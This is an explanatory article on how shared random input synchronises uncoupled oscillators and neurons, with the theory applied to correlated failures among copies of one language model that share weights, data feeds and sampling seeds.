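# Shared input noise and correlated failure in copies of one AI model

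## What does it mean for replicas to synchronise, and what can they share?

Noise-induced synchronisation occurs when systems that have no contact with one another fall into the same rhythm because the same random signal acts on all of them. Physicists have studied it mainly in oscillators, which are systems that repeat a cycle of their own, and neuroscientists know a version of it in nerve cells. Suppose a computer sends the same randomly fluctuating current into two neurons in separate dishes. Even if the neurons start at different points in their firing cycles, they may eventually fire at the same moments.

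Suppose a company uses a thousand copies of one language model to pay foreign invoices, and every copy takes the day's exchange rates from the same data feed. One morning the feed gives a rate of 10.8 instead of 1.08, and the copies send out a thousand wrong payments. These copies also had no contact with each other, and again a single disturbance reached them all. The resemblance may be superficial, which matters in practice because a company that wants its copies to fail together less often has to know whether they drifted into agreement over time or were alike from the start.

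### Oscillators, common noise and coupling

Things often synchronise because they influence one another, but shared noise can also synchronise oscillators that do not interact. The influence of one unit's state or output on another is called coupling. Nakao (2016), in *Phase reduction approach to synchronization of nonlinear oscillators*, recalls the best-known example, from the seventeenth century, when the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks on one wall had synchronised, each acting weakly on the other through the wall. The classic result on common noise concerns oscillators without coupling. Teramae and Tanaka, in *Robustness of the noise-induced phase synchronization*, apply the same weak random signal to identical, uncoupled oscillators and prove that the synchronised state is stable for a wide class of them. Ko (2026), in *Common Noise-Induced Group-Level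 Synchronization Between Uncoupled Groups of Oscillators*, also starts from the uncoupled case. Anyone who wants to apply the theory to copies of an AI model therefore does not need to find a connection between them first.

Left alone, each of these oscillators settles into a single closed cycle with a fixed period, and it returns to that cycle after a small push. Nakao's examples include heart cells, a circuit that flashes an LED, and a neuron that fires regularly under a steady current. An oscillator's position in its cycle is its phase, written φ. Nakao measures phase by time rather than distance, so halfway through the period the phase has covered half its range, even if the oscillator moves slowly through one part of the cycle and quickly through another.

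Two oscillators with the same phase can be in different states. A simple model neuron, for example, has two changing quantities, its voltage and the condition of its ion channels, and many combinations of the two have the same phase. Equal phase means nearly the same state only for oscillators that stay close to their cycle, which is one reason the theory assumes weak disturbances. How far a small push advances or delays an oscillator also depends on the phase at which it arrives, and this dependence is called the phase sensitivity, Z(φ). The stability proof relies on the fact that the same push shifts two oscillators at different phases by different amounts.

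Common noise is a random signal that reaches every unit in identical form, while private noise differs from unit to unit. Real systems usually have both. In Ko's model, every oscillator receives a mixture of the two, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how much of it is common.

A shared signal can still couple its recipients if they help to produce it. Nakao mentions people walking on a footbridge, whose steps help to produce the sway that acts on all of them. The exchange-rate feed does not couple the copies as long as the thousand payments do not move the rates. If the copies were trading and their trades moved the price, the price would couple them. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, built such a market, in which AI agents bet in turn and each receives the price resulting from earlier bets.

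Whether a common signal synchronises two units depends on whether a small difference between them grows or shrinks. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate of that change. If λ is −0.1 per second, the difference typically falls to about 37% of its size every ten seconds, and if λ is +0.1, it grows about 2.7-fold in the same time. Because λ is a long-run average, the difference can widen for a while under a random signal and still die out.

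Two units synchronise when they begin in different states and the difference between those states shrinks towards zero over time. Two units that begin in the same state and remain identical have not synchronised in this sense.

### Replicas, with and without a state

A language model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. A replica is one running copy of the model, and all replicas have the same weights. Text enters a replica as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it receives for one answer, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or data from a feed. The replica uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. These random draws are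 the sampling noise. Unless someone arranges otherwise, each replica makes its own draws, so sampling noise is private noise.

Temperature controls how much the random draws affect the output. At a low temperature the most likely token is chosen almost every time, while at a higher one unlikely tokens are chosen more often. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers, results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. Setting two replicas to 0 therefore reduces their private noise but does not quite remove it.

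Whatever a replica carries from one step to the next corresponds to an oscillator's state. In the simplest case, the replica carries nothing and answers from the current input alone, which makes it stateless. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each request for text is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for other companies' programs that call its models, so those programs must resend the whole conversation with every request.

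When the earlier answers are resent with the next question, what the model wrote at the first step affects what it writes at the second. The model on its own still keeps nothing, but the replica together with the program around it now has a state, which makes the replica stateful. The same holds if the provider stores the conversation, which both companies offer to do, or if an agent keeps notes in a file. Whether a replica is stateful therefore depends on how it is deployed, and the same weights can be used in both stateful and stateless replicas.

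Anthropic points out that developers can also write the model's "earlier answers" by hand. An experimenter can therefore start two replicas in states that differ by one chosen sentence, a degree of control that is hard to get over a living cell. The experiment would make sense as a test of synchronisation only with stateful replicas, since a stateless one has no history whose effects the new input could erase.

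### Same state, same output, same failure

When people say that copies of a model act as one, they may mean that the copies have reached the same state, give the same output, or fail on the same cases. These claims are easy to confuse, and none guarantees the next.

If two of the invoice replicas have contexts that match word for word, their states are the same, but their outputs can still differ. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to "pay" and 40% to "hold" for an unusual invoice, two replicas with separate draws will disagree on 48% of such invoices (0.6 × 0.4, doubled because either replica can be the one that pays).

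Now suppose both replicas write "pay in euros", one for an invoice from Vienna and the other for an invoice from Zurich that is in Swiss francs. The outputs agree, but only the second replica has failed. If both had worked on the same invoice and been marked by the same rule, identical outputs would have received identical marks. The marks can differ when the cases differ, or when the same action has different effects. For example, if two replicas both order the last printer in a warehouse, only one order succeeds.

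Replicas can both fail without producing the same output. If the right amount is 108 euros, a replica that pays 1,080 and one that pays 10.80 have both failed. Replicas can also produce the same output when their states have little in common. For example, a replica deep in a long exchange about customs duty may give the same "yes" as one that has only just started.

To show that replicas synchronise, a researcher has to start them in different states, give them the same inputs and measure how the difference between their states changes over time. Shared mistakes alone cannot show synchronisation, because replicas whose states never became more similar could make the same mistakes.

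Such a list can give the failure correlation, ρ. Each replica gets a row of numbers, with a 1 for every case it fails and a 0 for every case it gets right, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between two replicas' rows for the same cases. It is 1 if the replicas fail on exactly the same cases, 0 if their failures have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. Begin and colleagues use this measure for agents that run the same model with separate draws. It does not measure how often failures happen, so two replicas that each fail on only one case in a hundred have a ρ of 1 if it is the same case.

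The effective number of replicas, N_eff, is the number of independent replicas whose average answer would have the same variance as that of N correlated ones. Begin and colleagues compute it as N/(1+(N−1)ρ). If ρ were 0.5, for example, ten replicas would count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand as just under 2. As long as ρ is above 0, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding copies soon stops helping.

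### The four things that replicas can share

Replicas may behave alike because they share weights, input, or the random numbers used in sampling, or because they affect each other through some channel. Several of these causes may act at once, and distinguishing them takes some care.

Replicas share their weights by definition, just as the theory assumes that the oscillators are identical, with the same natural frequency and phase sensitivity. Replicas therefore also share weaknesses. If the model tends to misread dates in the American order, every copy will tend to misread them, even on different invoices, in different weeks and without any common signal.

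Replicas often share only part of their input. The invoice replicas all receive the same exchange rates but process different invoices. Errors that occur at unpredictable times in the exchange-rate feed are common noise for the replicas. The company also gives every copy the same standing instructions, but these do not fluctuate, so they are more like the steady current that keeps a neuron firing than like noise.

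Replicas can also share random numbers. A computer generates its random draws from a starting number, the seed, so two replicas with the same seed can receive the same sequence of draws. This is also common noise, but it enters through sampling rather than through the context. Replicas with equal draws can still produce different tokens if their contexts lead them to different probabilities. Suppose the draw is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each replica pays if the draw is below the probability it computed for "pay". A replica that computed 60% will pay, and one whose context led it to 50% will hold.

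A channel of influence exists when one replica's output can reach another's context, whether directly, through a file that both use, or through a price that both can move. This is the only one of the four things replicas can share that counts as coupling, because replicas can have the same weights, input and even random draws without affecting one another.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, injected the same current waveform repeatedly into single cells in slices of rat cortex, with trials a few seconds apart. The replicas are therefore one neuron on different trials, which is about as close to identical weights as biology allows. Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the receptors through which neighbouring cells might have interfered, and kept each series of trials under two minutes to limit slow drift. They could not control a small amount of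 remaining voltage noise, which was private to each trial. An earlier trial could affect a later one only through some lasting change in the cell.

Such trials on one neuron can be read as the behaviour of a whole group only if the neurons in the group do not interact strongly, an assumption that Toups, Fellous and colleagues (2012) state in *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics*. They also varied the strength of the current between trials, so that one cell could stand in for a group whose members differ slightly. Ermentrout, Urban and Galán (2009), in *Stochastic Synchrony in the Olfactory Bulb*, describe their experiment on mitral cells, the principal neurons of the brain region that first processes smell. They deliberately included private noise in the input, so the currents on different trials matched only in part.

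| Set-up | Weights, or the cell | Input | Random numbers | Channel of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainen and Sejnowski | Same cell | Same waveform | Separate: leftover noise in the cell | None between trials |
| Toups and colleagues | Same cell | Same waveform at varying strength | Separate | None between trials |
| Ermentrout and colleagues, mitral cell | Same cell | Partly the same | Separate | None between trials |
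| Invoice replicas on one feed | Same weights | Same rates, different invoices | Separate unless someone fixes the seed | None unless outputs reach other replicas |

Shared input is harder to separate from interaction between neurons in a living brain than in a dish. Ermentrout and colleagues propose that in the living olfactory bulb, the common part of the signal comes from granule cells, each of which inhibits many mitral cells. But mitral cells also excite the granule cells, so part of the shared input originates with the neurons that receive it, much as the walkers help to produce the sway of the footbridge.

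## How does common noise synchronise oscillators that do not interact?

How far a push shifts an oscillator depends on the oscillator's phase, so the same push can bring two oscillators closer together or drive them further apart. Over many pushes, the gap tends to shrink. The reason is easiest to see when the noise comes as separate kicks, which is the case researchers studied first.

### Random kicks

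Teramae and Tanaka trace the idea to Pikovskii (often spelled Pikovsky), whose 1984 paper *Synchronization and stochastization of array of self-excited oscillators by external noise* studied a population of oscillators that all receive the same impulses at random times. Pikovskii found that the impulses can make the synchronised state stable. *An analytical proof for synchronization of stochastic phase oscillator* (Sato, Doan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the shift an impulse caused in these oscillators varied with phase as a sine wave.

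Suppose that such an impulse shifts an oscillator's phase by 0.1 sin(2πθ), where θ is the phase when the impulse arrives, measured as a fraction of the cycle from 0 to 1. Hata, Shimokawa and colleagues (2010) use this response in their simulations in *Synchronization of uncoupled oscillators by common gamma impulses*. If two oscillators are at 0.50 and 0.52, the impulse leaves the first unchanged and delays the second by about 0.0125, so the gap narrows from 0.02 to 0.0075. If they are at 0 and 0.02, the impulse advances the second by the same amount, and the gap widens to 0.0325.

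The first kick multiplied the gap by about 0.37 and the second by about 1.63. These factors are equally far from 1, but one kick of each kind, in either order, leaves 0.37 × 1.63 of the gap, or about 61%. Equal percentage gains and losses compound to a net loss, just as an investment that loses half its value and then gains 50% ends up a quarter down.

The same holds for other response curves. If a kick shifts the phase by G(θ), it multiplies a small gap by 1 + G′(θ), where G′ is the slope of G. Over a full cycle G returns to its starting value, so its slope averages zero and the factor averages exactly 1. But whether the gap grows or shrinks over the long run depends on the average logarithm of the factor, and the logarithm of 1 + x is never more than x. Hata, Arai and colleagues (2011) use this inequality in *Optimal phase response curves for stochastic synchronization of limit-cycle oscillators*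 to show that λ cannot be positive for kicks that come rarely and at random. For the sine response above, the gap shrinks by about 11% per kick over the long run.

Their proof requires the slope G′ to stay above −1. If the slope is steeper than that, a kick can throw one oscillator past the other, and strong kicks of this kind can drive oscillators apart. At a slope of exactly −1, the kick closes the gap between the two oscillators. If the curve had that slope over the whole cycle apart from one sudden jump, a single kick would put all the oscillators at the same phase.

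### From the phase equation to the Lyapunov exponent

Teramae and Tanaka work with a weak signal that fluctuates all the time. They take it to be Gaussian white noise, ξ(t), which averages zero and whose value at one moment gives no information about its value at any other. A number D sets its strength: if one adds up the noise over a time t, the total has a variance of 2Dt. Each oscillator then obeys

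dX/dt = F(X) + ξ(t).

X is the oscillator's full state, such as the voltage and ion channels of a model neuron, and F describes how that state changes without noise. F and ξ are the same for every oscillator.

The next step reduces this equation to one for the phase alone. Once the oscillator is back on its cycle after a weak push, all that remains of the push is a shift in phase, and Z(φ) gives the size of that shift per unit of push. The result is the phase equation,

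dφ/dt = ω + Z(φ)ξ(t),

in which φ runs from 0 to 2π and ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, so that an undisturbed cycle takes 2π/ω.

Two oscillators with the same ω, Z and ξ(t) can differ only in phase. If their phases are equal at some moment, the right-hand sides of their equations are also equal, so both phases change at the same rate and stay equal from then on. Common noise can bring two identical oscillators into step, but it cannot separate them afterwards.

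It remains to find out what happens to two phases that are close but not equal. Let ψ be the small difference between them. Subtracting one phase equation from the other removes ω and leaves

dψ/dt = Z′(φ)ψξ(t),

where Z′ is the slope of Z. Only the slope matters, because a push that shifts both oscillators equally does not change the difference. Since ψ also appears on the right, each push changes the difference by a proportion of its current size, as the kicks did. Taking the logarithm turns these repeated multiplications into a sum:

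d ln|ψ|/dt = Z′(φ)ξ(t).

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average of the right-hand side. Each push moves the phase while it acts, which changes the slope Z′ that multiplies the rest of the push. The slope and the noise are therefore correlated, so the average of their product can be nonzero even though ξ is positive as often as it is negative.

Teramae and Tanaka deal with this by rewriting the equation in a form devised by the mathematician Kiyosi Itô, in which the phase at each instant does not depend on the noise about to arrive. For a single noise signal, the equation becomes

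d ln|ψ|/dt = D(ZZ′)′ − D(Z′)² + Z′ξ(t).

The last term now really does average zero. The term D(ZZ′)′ is the slope of a quantity that returns to its starting value after every cycle, so its positive and negative parts cancel if the oscillator spends equal time at every phase. That is very nearly so when the noise is weak, meaning that D is much smaller than ω. Only −D(Z′)² is left, and it is the continuous counterpart of the loss from compounding: a factor of 1 + x and a factor of 1 − x multiply to 1 − x². Averaged over the cycle, it gives

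λ = −(D/2π) ∫ Z′(φ)² dφ,

with the integral running from 0 to 2π. If the noise acts on several parts of the state at once, D becomes a table of variances, and the formula reads λ = −(1/2π) ∫ Z′DZ′ dφ.

λ is never positive, because the squared term in the formula cannot be negative. It is zero only if Z is constant, in which case every push shifts all the oscillators by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The formula depends on no other property of the oscillator, so the result covers a wide class of them. Some sources, including Nakao and *Noise-induced Synchronization of Crystal Oscillators* (2017), print 4π where Teramae and Tanaka have 2π. They measure the noise by ε, where ε² = 2D, so the results agree.

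### A worked example

Teramae and Tanaka test the formula on an oscillator with Z(φ) = sin φ, ω = 1 and D = 0.1. The slope of sin φ is cos φ, and the integral of cos²φ over a cycle is π, so λ = −D/2 = −0.05. A small phase difference therefore halves in about 14 units of time (ln 2 divided by 0.05), or about 2.2 cycles of 2π units each.

Individual runs can differ widely from this average. The term Z′ξ makes the logarithm of the difference fluctuate randomly, with a variance that grows by about 0.1 per unit of time in this example. After 14 units, the difference is still larger than it was at the start in roughly a quarter of runs. After 200 units, it is larger in only about one run in eighty, because the steady decline grows in proportion to time, while the typical size of the random fluctuations grows only with the square root of time.

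In the simulations of Teramae and Tanaka, the phase difference decayed exponentially, fluctuating around the predicted line, and doubling the noise doubled the rate of decay. These simulations used the phase equation, so they could not be used to check whether the reduction to a phase was sound. Teramae and Tanaka therefore also simulated the full state of a Stuart–Landau oscillator, a standard model with two variables, and compared the resulting λ with the formula. Nakao reports a similar comparison for a model neuron, and an experiment in which a circuit that flashes an LED repeated its behaviour when it received the same sequence of random impulses again.

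### Locking to a periodic signal

A periodic signal can also synchronise uncoupled oscillators, but it does so by making each one lock to the signal. An oscillator is locked when it settles at a fixed phase relative to the signal, as the human body clock does with day and night. Two identical oscillators locked to the same signal usually end up in step with each other.

An oscillator locks to a periodic signal only if their frequencies are nearly equal or close to another simple ratio, such as two cycles of the oscillator to one of the signal. In Nakao's example, an oscillator with Z = sin φ receives a sine-wave signal of strength 0.1. It locks if the two frequencies differ by less than 0.05, so for ω = 1 the signal's frequency must lie between 0.95 and 1.05. If the mismatch is larger, the oscillator keeps slipping out of step. White noise contains all frequencies in equal strength, so it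 does not have to be tuned to the oscillator, and ω does not appear in the formula for λ.

In their work on gamma impulses, Hata and colleagues compared the two effects by driving uncoupled oscillators with common impulses. They varied the intervals between impulses from almost periodic to completely random, while keeping the average interval equal to the oscillators' period. The oscillators synchronised with each other in every case, apart from small differences caused by a little private noise. Almost periodic impulses arrived at nearly the same phase of the oscillators' cycle each time, while completely random impulses arrived at any phase with roughly equal probability. Detecting noise-induced synchronisation therefore requires comparing the oscillators with one another, because comparing one oscillator with the latest impulse would show almost nothing.

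### Oscillators that start far apart

The Lyapunov exponent describes only small differences. As *Noise-induced synchronization and clustering in ensembles of uncoupled limit-cycle oscillators* (2007) points out, a negative λ shows that the synchronised state is locally stable, but does not show what oscillators do when they start far apart.

Nakao, Arai and colleagues, in *Synchrony of limit-cycle oscillators induced by random external impulses*, describe how oscillators with very different phases get close enough for the result to apply. Random impulses make each phase wander around the cycle. Eventually two phases come close by chance, and from then on their difference tends to shrink. They simulated 50 Stuart–Landau oscillators and 50 Hodgkin–Huxley-type model neurons, all with random starting phases. Both populations gradually synchronised almost completely under common impulses of moderate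 strength, but neither synchronised without common impulses.

Sato and colleagues go further and conclude that any two starting phases converge with probability 1. They also prove that λ is negative without assuming weak noise, provided that Z is not constant and has a nonzero slope wherever it equals zero. The weak-noise assumption had allowed Teramae and Tanaka to treat all phases as equally likely. Under strong noise, an oscillator spends more time at some phases than at others, so the term D(ZZ′)′ no longer cancels by itself. The proof by Sato and colleagues starts from the phase equation, however, and strong noise may push a real oscillator so far from its cycle that the equation no longer describes it.

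The claim about any two starting phases also requires that Z not repeat within a cycle. For example, Z = sin 2φ meets both of the stated requirements but goes through its values twice per cycle. Two oscillators that start exactly half a cycle apart then always have the same sensitivity, so every push shifts them equally and they stay half a cycle apart. Small differences still shrink because λ is negative, but a large population would gather at two opposite phases instead of one.

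When the oscillators converge, the phase of each one after a long time depends on the noise it has received and hardly at all on where it started. Sato and colleagues also prove a version of this result. The result explains how the randomly driven oscillators of Hata and colleagues could reach the same phase even though no single impulse determined it, because they had all received the same sequence of impulses.

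### Noise that changes slowly

Real signals are never quite white, because their value at one moment usually resembles their value shortly before. *Noise Induced Phase Synchronization of a General Class of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (Teramae and Tanaka, 2006) extends the result to weak noise that is correlated over time in this way, and shows that λ remains negative. In the paper's formula, only fluctuations at the oscillator's own frequency and its multiples contribute to λ, and each contributes only to the extent that Z contains a wave of that frequency.

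For Z = sin φ, only fluctuations at the frequency ω affect λ. Suppose the noise in the worked example stays correlated with its earlier values for about one unit of time, but keeps the same strength at very low frequencies. The formula then gives λ = −0.025, so a small difference takes 28 units of time to halve instead of 14. Noise that drifts much more slowly than the oscillator turns barely affects the gap between two oscillators, even if it shifts both of them considerably.

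### Groups that agree while their members do not

Private noise keeps individual oscillators from synchronising completely, but Ko shows that whole groups can still synchronise with each other. The model has two groups of 1,000 oscillators each, with no coupling between the groups. Each oscillator receives its own private noise and a common noise shared by both groups. Ko uses an order parameter R to measure how closely a group's members are in step. R is 1 if they all have the same phase and 0 if their phases cancel out around the cycle. R and the group's average phase together describe the group's overall rhythm.

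In one simulation, the first group began with its phases scattered over the whole cycle, and the second with all its phases in the first tenth of the cycle. Half of the noise variance was common to both groups. Neither group fully synchronised, and R varied widely in both. After a while, however, R rose and fell in the same way in both groups, and their average phases also agreed. When Ko instead gave each group its own common noise, the two rhythms remained unrelated.

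When the oscillators were identical and uncoupled, the rhythms of the two groups matched almost perfectly even with only about a tenth of the noise in common. Ko also gave the oscillators different natural frequencies, drawn for both groups from the same distribution. A spread of 0.02 around an average of 2π made little difference, but with a spread of 0.1 the groups needed about three tenths of their noise in common. Groups whose members were coupled also synchronised, although strong coupling could hinder this when the noise was weak.

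Ko explains the result for uncoupled oscillators by comparing the two groups' phase distributions. Where the distributions overlap, the groups have equal shares of their oscillators at the same phases. Common noise moves these matching shares in the same way, and in very large groups private noise also spreads them in the same way, so they continue to match. Private noise also scatters the unmatched oscillators, and some from each group land at the same phases. The overlap therefore grows until the two distributions coincide, even though private noise keeps the oscillators within each group apart.

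This argument assumes infinitely large groups. In the simulations, the remaining difference between the groups shrank in proportion to one over the square root of group size, as expected if it came from private noise that had not fully averaged out. Ko has no such proof for groups with internal coupling, because each group's rhythm then affects its own members and the matching shares may not move alike.

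### Conditions for synchronisation

Teramae and Tanaka's theorem assumes that the same weak noise reaches every oscillator at the same time. In practice, two oscillators synchronise only if four further conditions hold, and replicas of an AI model do not obviously meet all of them.

- The oscillators must be identical, with the same natural frequency and the same Z. Ko's groups could tolerate some variety, but their members then never came fully into step, even when all the noise was common. Replicas have the same weights, so they come close to meeting this condition.
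- Z must be smooth, so that a tiny difference in phase makes only a tiny difference to the effect of a push. The proof requires Z to have a second derivative. A language model picks either one token or another, with nothing in between, so a tiny difference in its probabilities can sometimes change the whole of the text that follows.
- Each oscillator must carry its phase from one moment to the next, and the influence of its starting phase must be able to fade. That rules out stateless replicas. A stateful replica does carry something forward, but an early sentence that stays in its context may go on affecting its answers indefinitely.
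- The noise must last long enough. In the example with Z = sin φ, two oscillators typically still have about a fifth of their original difference after five cycles, and they need about fifteen cycles to bring it down to 1%.

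## Do real neurons synchronise under common noise?

In slices of brain tissue, unconnected neurons fire in step when the same fluctuating current drives them. The effect is strongest when a single cell is used to represent all the neurons and the whole current is shared. It weakens when part of the current differs between neurons, and weakens further when the cells themselves differ. Common noise may also produce the synchronised rhythms of a living brain, but this is less certain because neurons there are also connected to each other.

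### The same current again and again

Mainen and Sejnowski wanted to know why neurons in the cerebral cortex fire so irregularly. The irregularity could carry information or be noise that arises inside each cell. They injected current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex, close to where a cell generates its spikes, the brief voltage pulses it uses to signal other cells. They repeated each current 20 to 25 times and compared the spike times.

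The first current was constant and lasted 0.9 seconds. The number of spikes hardly changed from trial to trial, but their timing became less consistent as each trial went on. The standard deviation of spike timing was 0.62 milliseconds for the first spike and 31 milliseconds for the last. Each interval between spikes varied a little, and these errors added up because nothing corrected them. In a cell that fires about 14 times a second, like Mainen and Sejnowski's example, independent errors of 9 milliseconds per interval would be enough to produce this spread.

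They then added random fluctuations to the constant current and repeated the same fluctuations on every trial. The spikes stayed aligned until the end. To measure the alignment, Mainen and Sejnowski pooled the trials and looked for moments when the firing rate rose above three times its average. In the most reliable series from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell in these clusters, and the standard deviation within a cluster was less than 1 millisecond. Larger fluctuations made the spikes more reliable, while slower fluctuations made them less reliable and less precise.

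The trials serve as uncoupled replicas of one neuron. They differed mainly in the cell's own voltage noise, which measured 0.05 to 0.5 millivolts at rest, while the injected fluctuations moved the voltage by up to about 25 millivolts.

All the trials began with the cell at rest, in nearly the same state, so any later differences between them had to come from the cell's private noise. That noise made the trials diverge under constant current. The cell was presumably just as noisy under the fluctuating current, but the trials stayed together, so the common signal must have kept removing the differences.

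On some trials a spike was extra, missing or shifted by tens of milliseconds, and sometimes one extra or missing spike changed the timing of several that followed. Nearly all spikes still fell in the shared clusters, so a trial that deviated must usually have returned to the same timing as the others.

### Strong and weak fluctuations

This probably happened through sudden, strong inputs rather than the gradual convergence that the formula for λ describes, since the formula assumes weak noise. Mainen and Sejnowski averaged the current that preceded each spike and found that it typically rose steeply 5 to 10 milliseconds beforehand. The rise was about as large as the effect of ten excitatory inputs from other neurons arriving within 10 milliseconds. An input of that size can make a cell fire from many different phases. If the cell's firing was out of step between two trials, it then fires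 at the same time in both and starts its next interval in step, much as a single strong kick can put all oscillators at the same phase.

Simulations and theory suggest that such resetting does not depend on the details of the cell. According to *Reliability of spike timing is a general property of spiking model neurons* (2003), aperiodic currents produce reproducible spikes in a broad class of model neurons, even when the starting state changes, a condition Mainen and Sejnowski did not test. Under a periodic current, the same model can settle into one of several stable responses, depending on its starting state. Real neurons outside the cortex also respond reliably to repeated noise. Ermentrout and colleagues credit Bryant and Segundo with showing this in a mollusc in 1976.

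Evidence also comes from weak fluctuations, which are closer to the theory. Ermentrout and colleagues report that cells firing about 40 times a second were most reliable when the fluctuations stayed correlated for about 4 milliseconds. In theory, the best correlation time for an oscillator whose phase sensitivity is a sine wave is its period divided by 2π, which is almost exactly 4 milliseconds for a period of 25 milliseconds. If the overall size of the fluctuations is fixed, this correlation time maximises their power at the oscillator's own frequency. Mainen and Sejnowski used stronger fluctuations and saw no such optimum, only a decline in reliability as the fluctuations became slower. A best correlation time that depends on the cell's period is hard to explain by strong resetting alone, and it suggests that the phase theory describes real neurons under weak input.

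### Partly shared noise in the olfactory bulb

In 2006 Roberto Galán and colleagues published an experiment on mitral cells that they hoped would explain the olfactory bulb's electrical oscillations of 30 to 100 cycles a second (Hz). These oscillations are large enough to record only if many mitral cells fire together. Mitral cells suit the theory well because they behave much like oscillators with a fixed frequency. In a living animal, a mitral cell may fire anything from two to six spikes at the peak of a breathing cycle, but the spikes come about 25 milliseconds apart however many there are.

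The usual explanation of the rhythm is that mitral cells are coupled through the granule cells, so when one mitral cell fires, the inhibition it triggers makes others pause and resume with it. Ermentrout, Urban and Galán, who all took part in the 2006 experiment, object that this inhibition takes about 350 milliseconds to fade, or 14 cycles at 40 Hz, which is too slow to time individual spikes. But the slow inhibition consists of many small events that each fade within about 10 milliseconds. On this account, the slow inhibition keeps the firing rate within a narrow range, and the fast events act as common noise.

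To test whether such noise would be enough, the experimenters injected pairs of random currents into a mitral cell, one current after the other. Each current combined a part common to the pair with a part of its own, in proportions the experimenters chose. Few spikes coincided when the two currents were unrelated, but many more did when the currents were 80% correlated. The rhythm common to the two responses also grew stronger as the correlation rose, mainly between 15 and 40 Hz, although the currents themselves had no rhythm.

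Because one cell produced both responses, coupling between mitral cells cannot explain the result. To explain the rhythm of the whole bulb, Ermentrout and colleagues had to weigh the alternatives using other experiments. The rhythm continues after surgeons cut the connections from the cortex, so it does not need cortical feedback. It stops when drugs block inhibition, but that would happen whether the inhibition coupled the cells or supplied them with common noise. In slices, the synchrony also stops when drugs block gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. This is hard to explain by common noise alone. The 2006 experiment therefore shows that common noise can partly synchronise mitral cells, but not that it produces the bulb's rhythm.

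### How differences between cells weaken the effect

Neurons of the same type differ from one another. Burton, Ermentrout and Urban (2012), in *Intrinsic heterogeneity in oscillatory dynamics limits correlation-induced neural synchronization*, measured how much these differences affect synchronisation. They recorded from mitral cells in slices of mouse olfactory bulb and gave each cell a constant current to make it fire fairly regularly, at 15 to 75 Hz. They added fluctuations much weaker than those of Mainen and Sejnowski, too weak to determine the spike times by themselves.

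They first estimated the phase sensitivity of 43 cells from the average current before a spike. In every cell, an excitatory input could advance or delay the next spike, depending on when it arrived. The amplitude of this effect varied widely across cells, with a standard deviation about half the mean.

For the main comparison, they gave 27 of the cells pairs of currents that shared part of their signal. To simulate two identical neurons, they compared a cell's response to one current of a pair with the same cell's response to the other. To simulate two natural neurons, they compared it with a different cell's response to the other current. They recorded the cells one at a time and in different slices, so the cells could not have influenced each other. A parameter from 0 to 1 set the weight of the shared signal in each current. By their mixing formula, a value of 0.8 gives two currents with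 a correlation of about 0.94, so the parameter is not an ordinary correlation coefficient.

Synchrony rose with the common share in both comparisons, but it was consistently lower between different cells than between a cell and itself. Among cells whose firing rates differed by less than 5 Hz, differences in phase sensitivity reduced synchrony by up to 30% of the greatest synchrony that a cell achieved with itself. Burton and colleagues saw a loss as large when they lowered the setting by 0.1. A difference of about 10 Hz in firing rate reduced synchrony by up to 25%, and both kinds of difference together reduced it by up to 40%. Even cells whose rates were 20 Hz apart showed some synchrony.

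Burton and colleagues then replaced each cell with a phase equation containing its measured phase sensitivity and firing rate, plus private noise. The model pairs lost at least as much synchrony as the real ones, so differences in phase sensitivity and firing rate are enough to account for the loss. Giving all the models the same phase sensitivity restored most of the synchrony when their firing rates were similar. It made no significant difference when the rates were 15 to 20 Hz apart, because the mismatch in firing rate then had the larger effect.

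Two different cells may also settle into a regular lag, with one tending to fire slightly after the other. Their responses to the common signal are still related, but counting only coinciding spikes would underestimate how closely they follow it.

Differences between neurons do not always reduce synchrony. Zhou, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of neuronal heterogeneity on correlated colored noise-induced synchronization*, used the same 27 cells and the 85 pairs with similar firing rates. Cells synchronise best when the advances and delays in their phase sensitivity nearly cancel over a cycle, and less well when they mostly advance. If the two input currents have little in common, a good synchroniser paired with a bad one can synchronise better than two copies of the bad one.

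Using phase sensitivities measured from the recorded cells, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the mixed pair would synchronise better than two copies of the worse cell in 26 of the 85 pairs. The average gain reached 36%, but this was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 because synchrony was so low to begin with. With fully common input the advantage disappears, because only identical cells can then synchronise perfectly.

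Comparing copies of one AI model is like comparing a cell with itself, so the copies should not show the loss of synchrony caused by differences between cells.

### Neurons in working circuits

These experiments injected current through an electrode, whereas a neuron in a living brain receives its input through synapses, the junctions at which one neuron acts on another. Synapses transmit unreliably. Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately bypassed synaptic transmission, which they expected to make spike timing less precise. If the same spike reaches two neurons through two synapses and only one synapse transmits it, only one neuron receives that part of the shared signal. The neurons may also share little input to begin with. Burton and colleagues note that input correlations in several brain areas are around 0.2, far below those that gave the clearest synchrony in slices.

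However, neurons that share natural input do fire together. In fruit flies, Kazama and Wilson (2009) recorded simultaneously from pairs of neurons that shared a glomerulus, a small cluster where smell receptors of the same kind deliver their signals. The exact timing of the two neurons' spikes was correlated, both with and without an odour. In *Cell and circuit origins of fast network oscillations*, Burton and Urban (2021) recorded from pairs of cells in mouse slices with working circuits, using light to activate the inputs from the nose. Cells that shared a glomerulus were more synchronous, and the excitation that passes sideways between cells there did not explain this, which supports a role for common input. But mitral cells, on which Galán and colleagues built their case, synchronised only weakly and less than the neighbouring tufted cells, so mitral cells may not be the main source of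 the bulb's fast rhythms.

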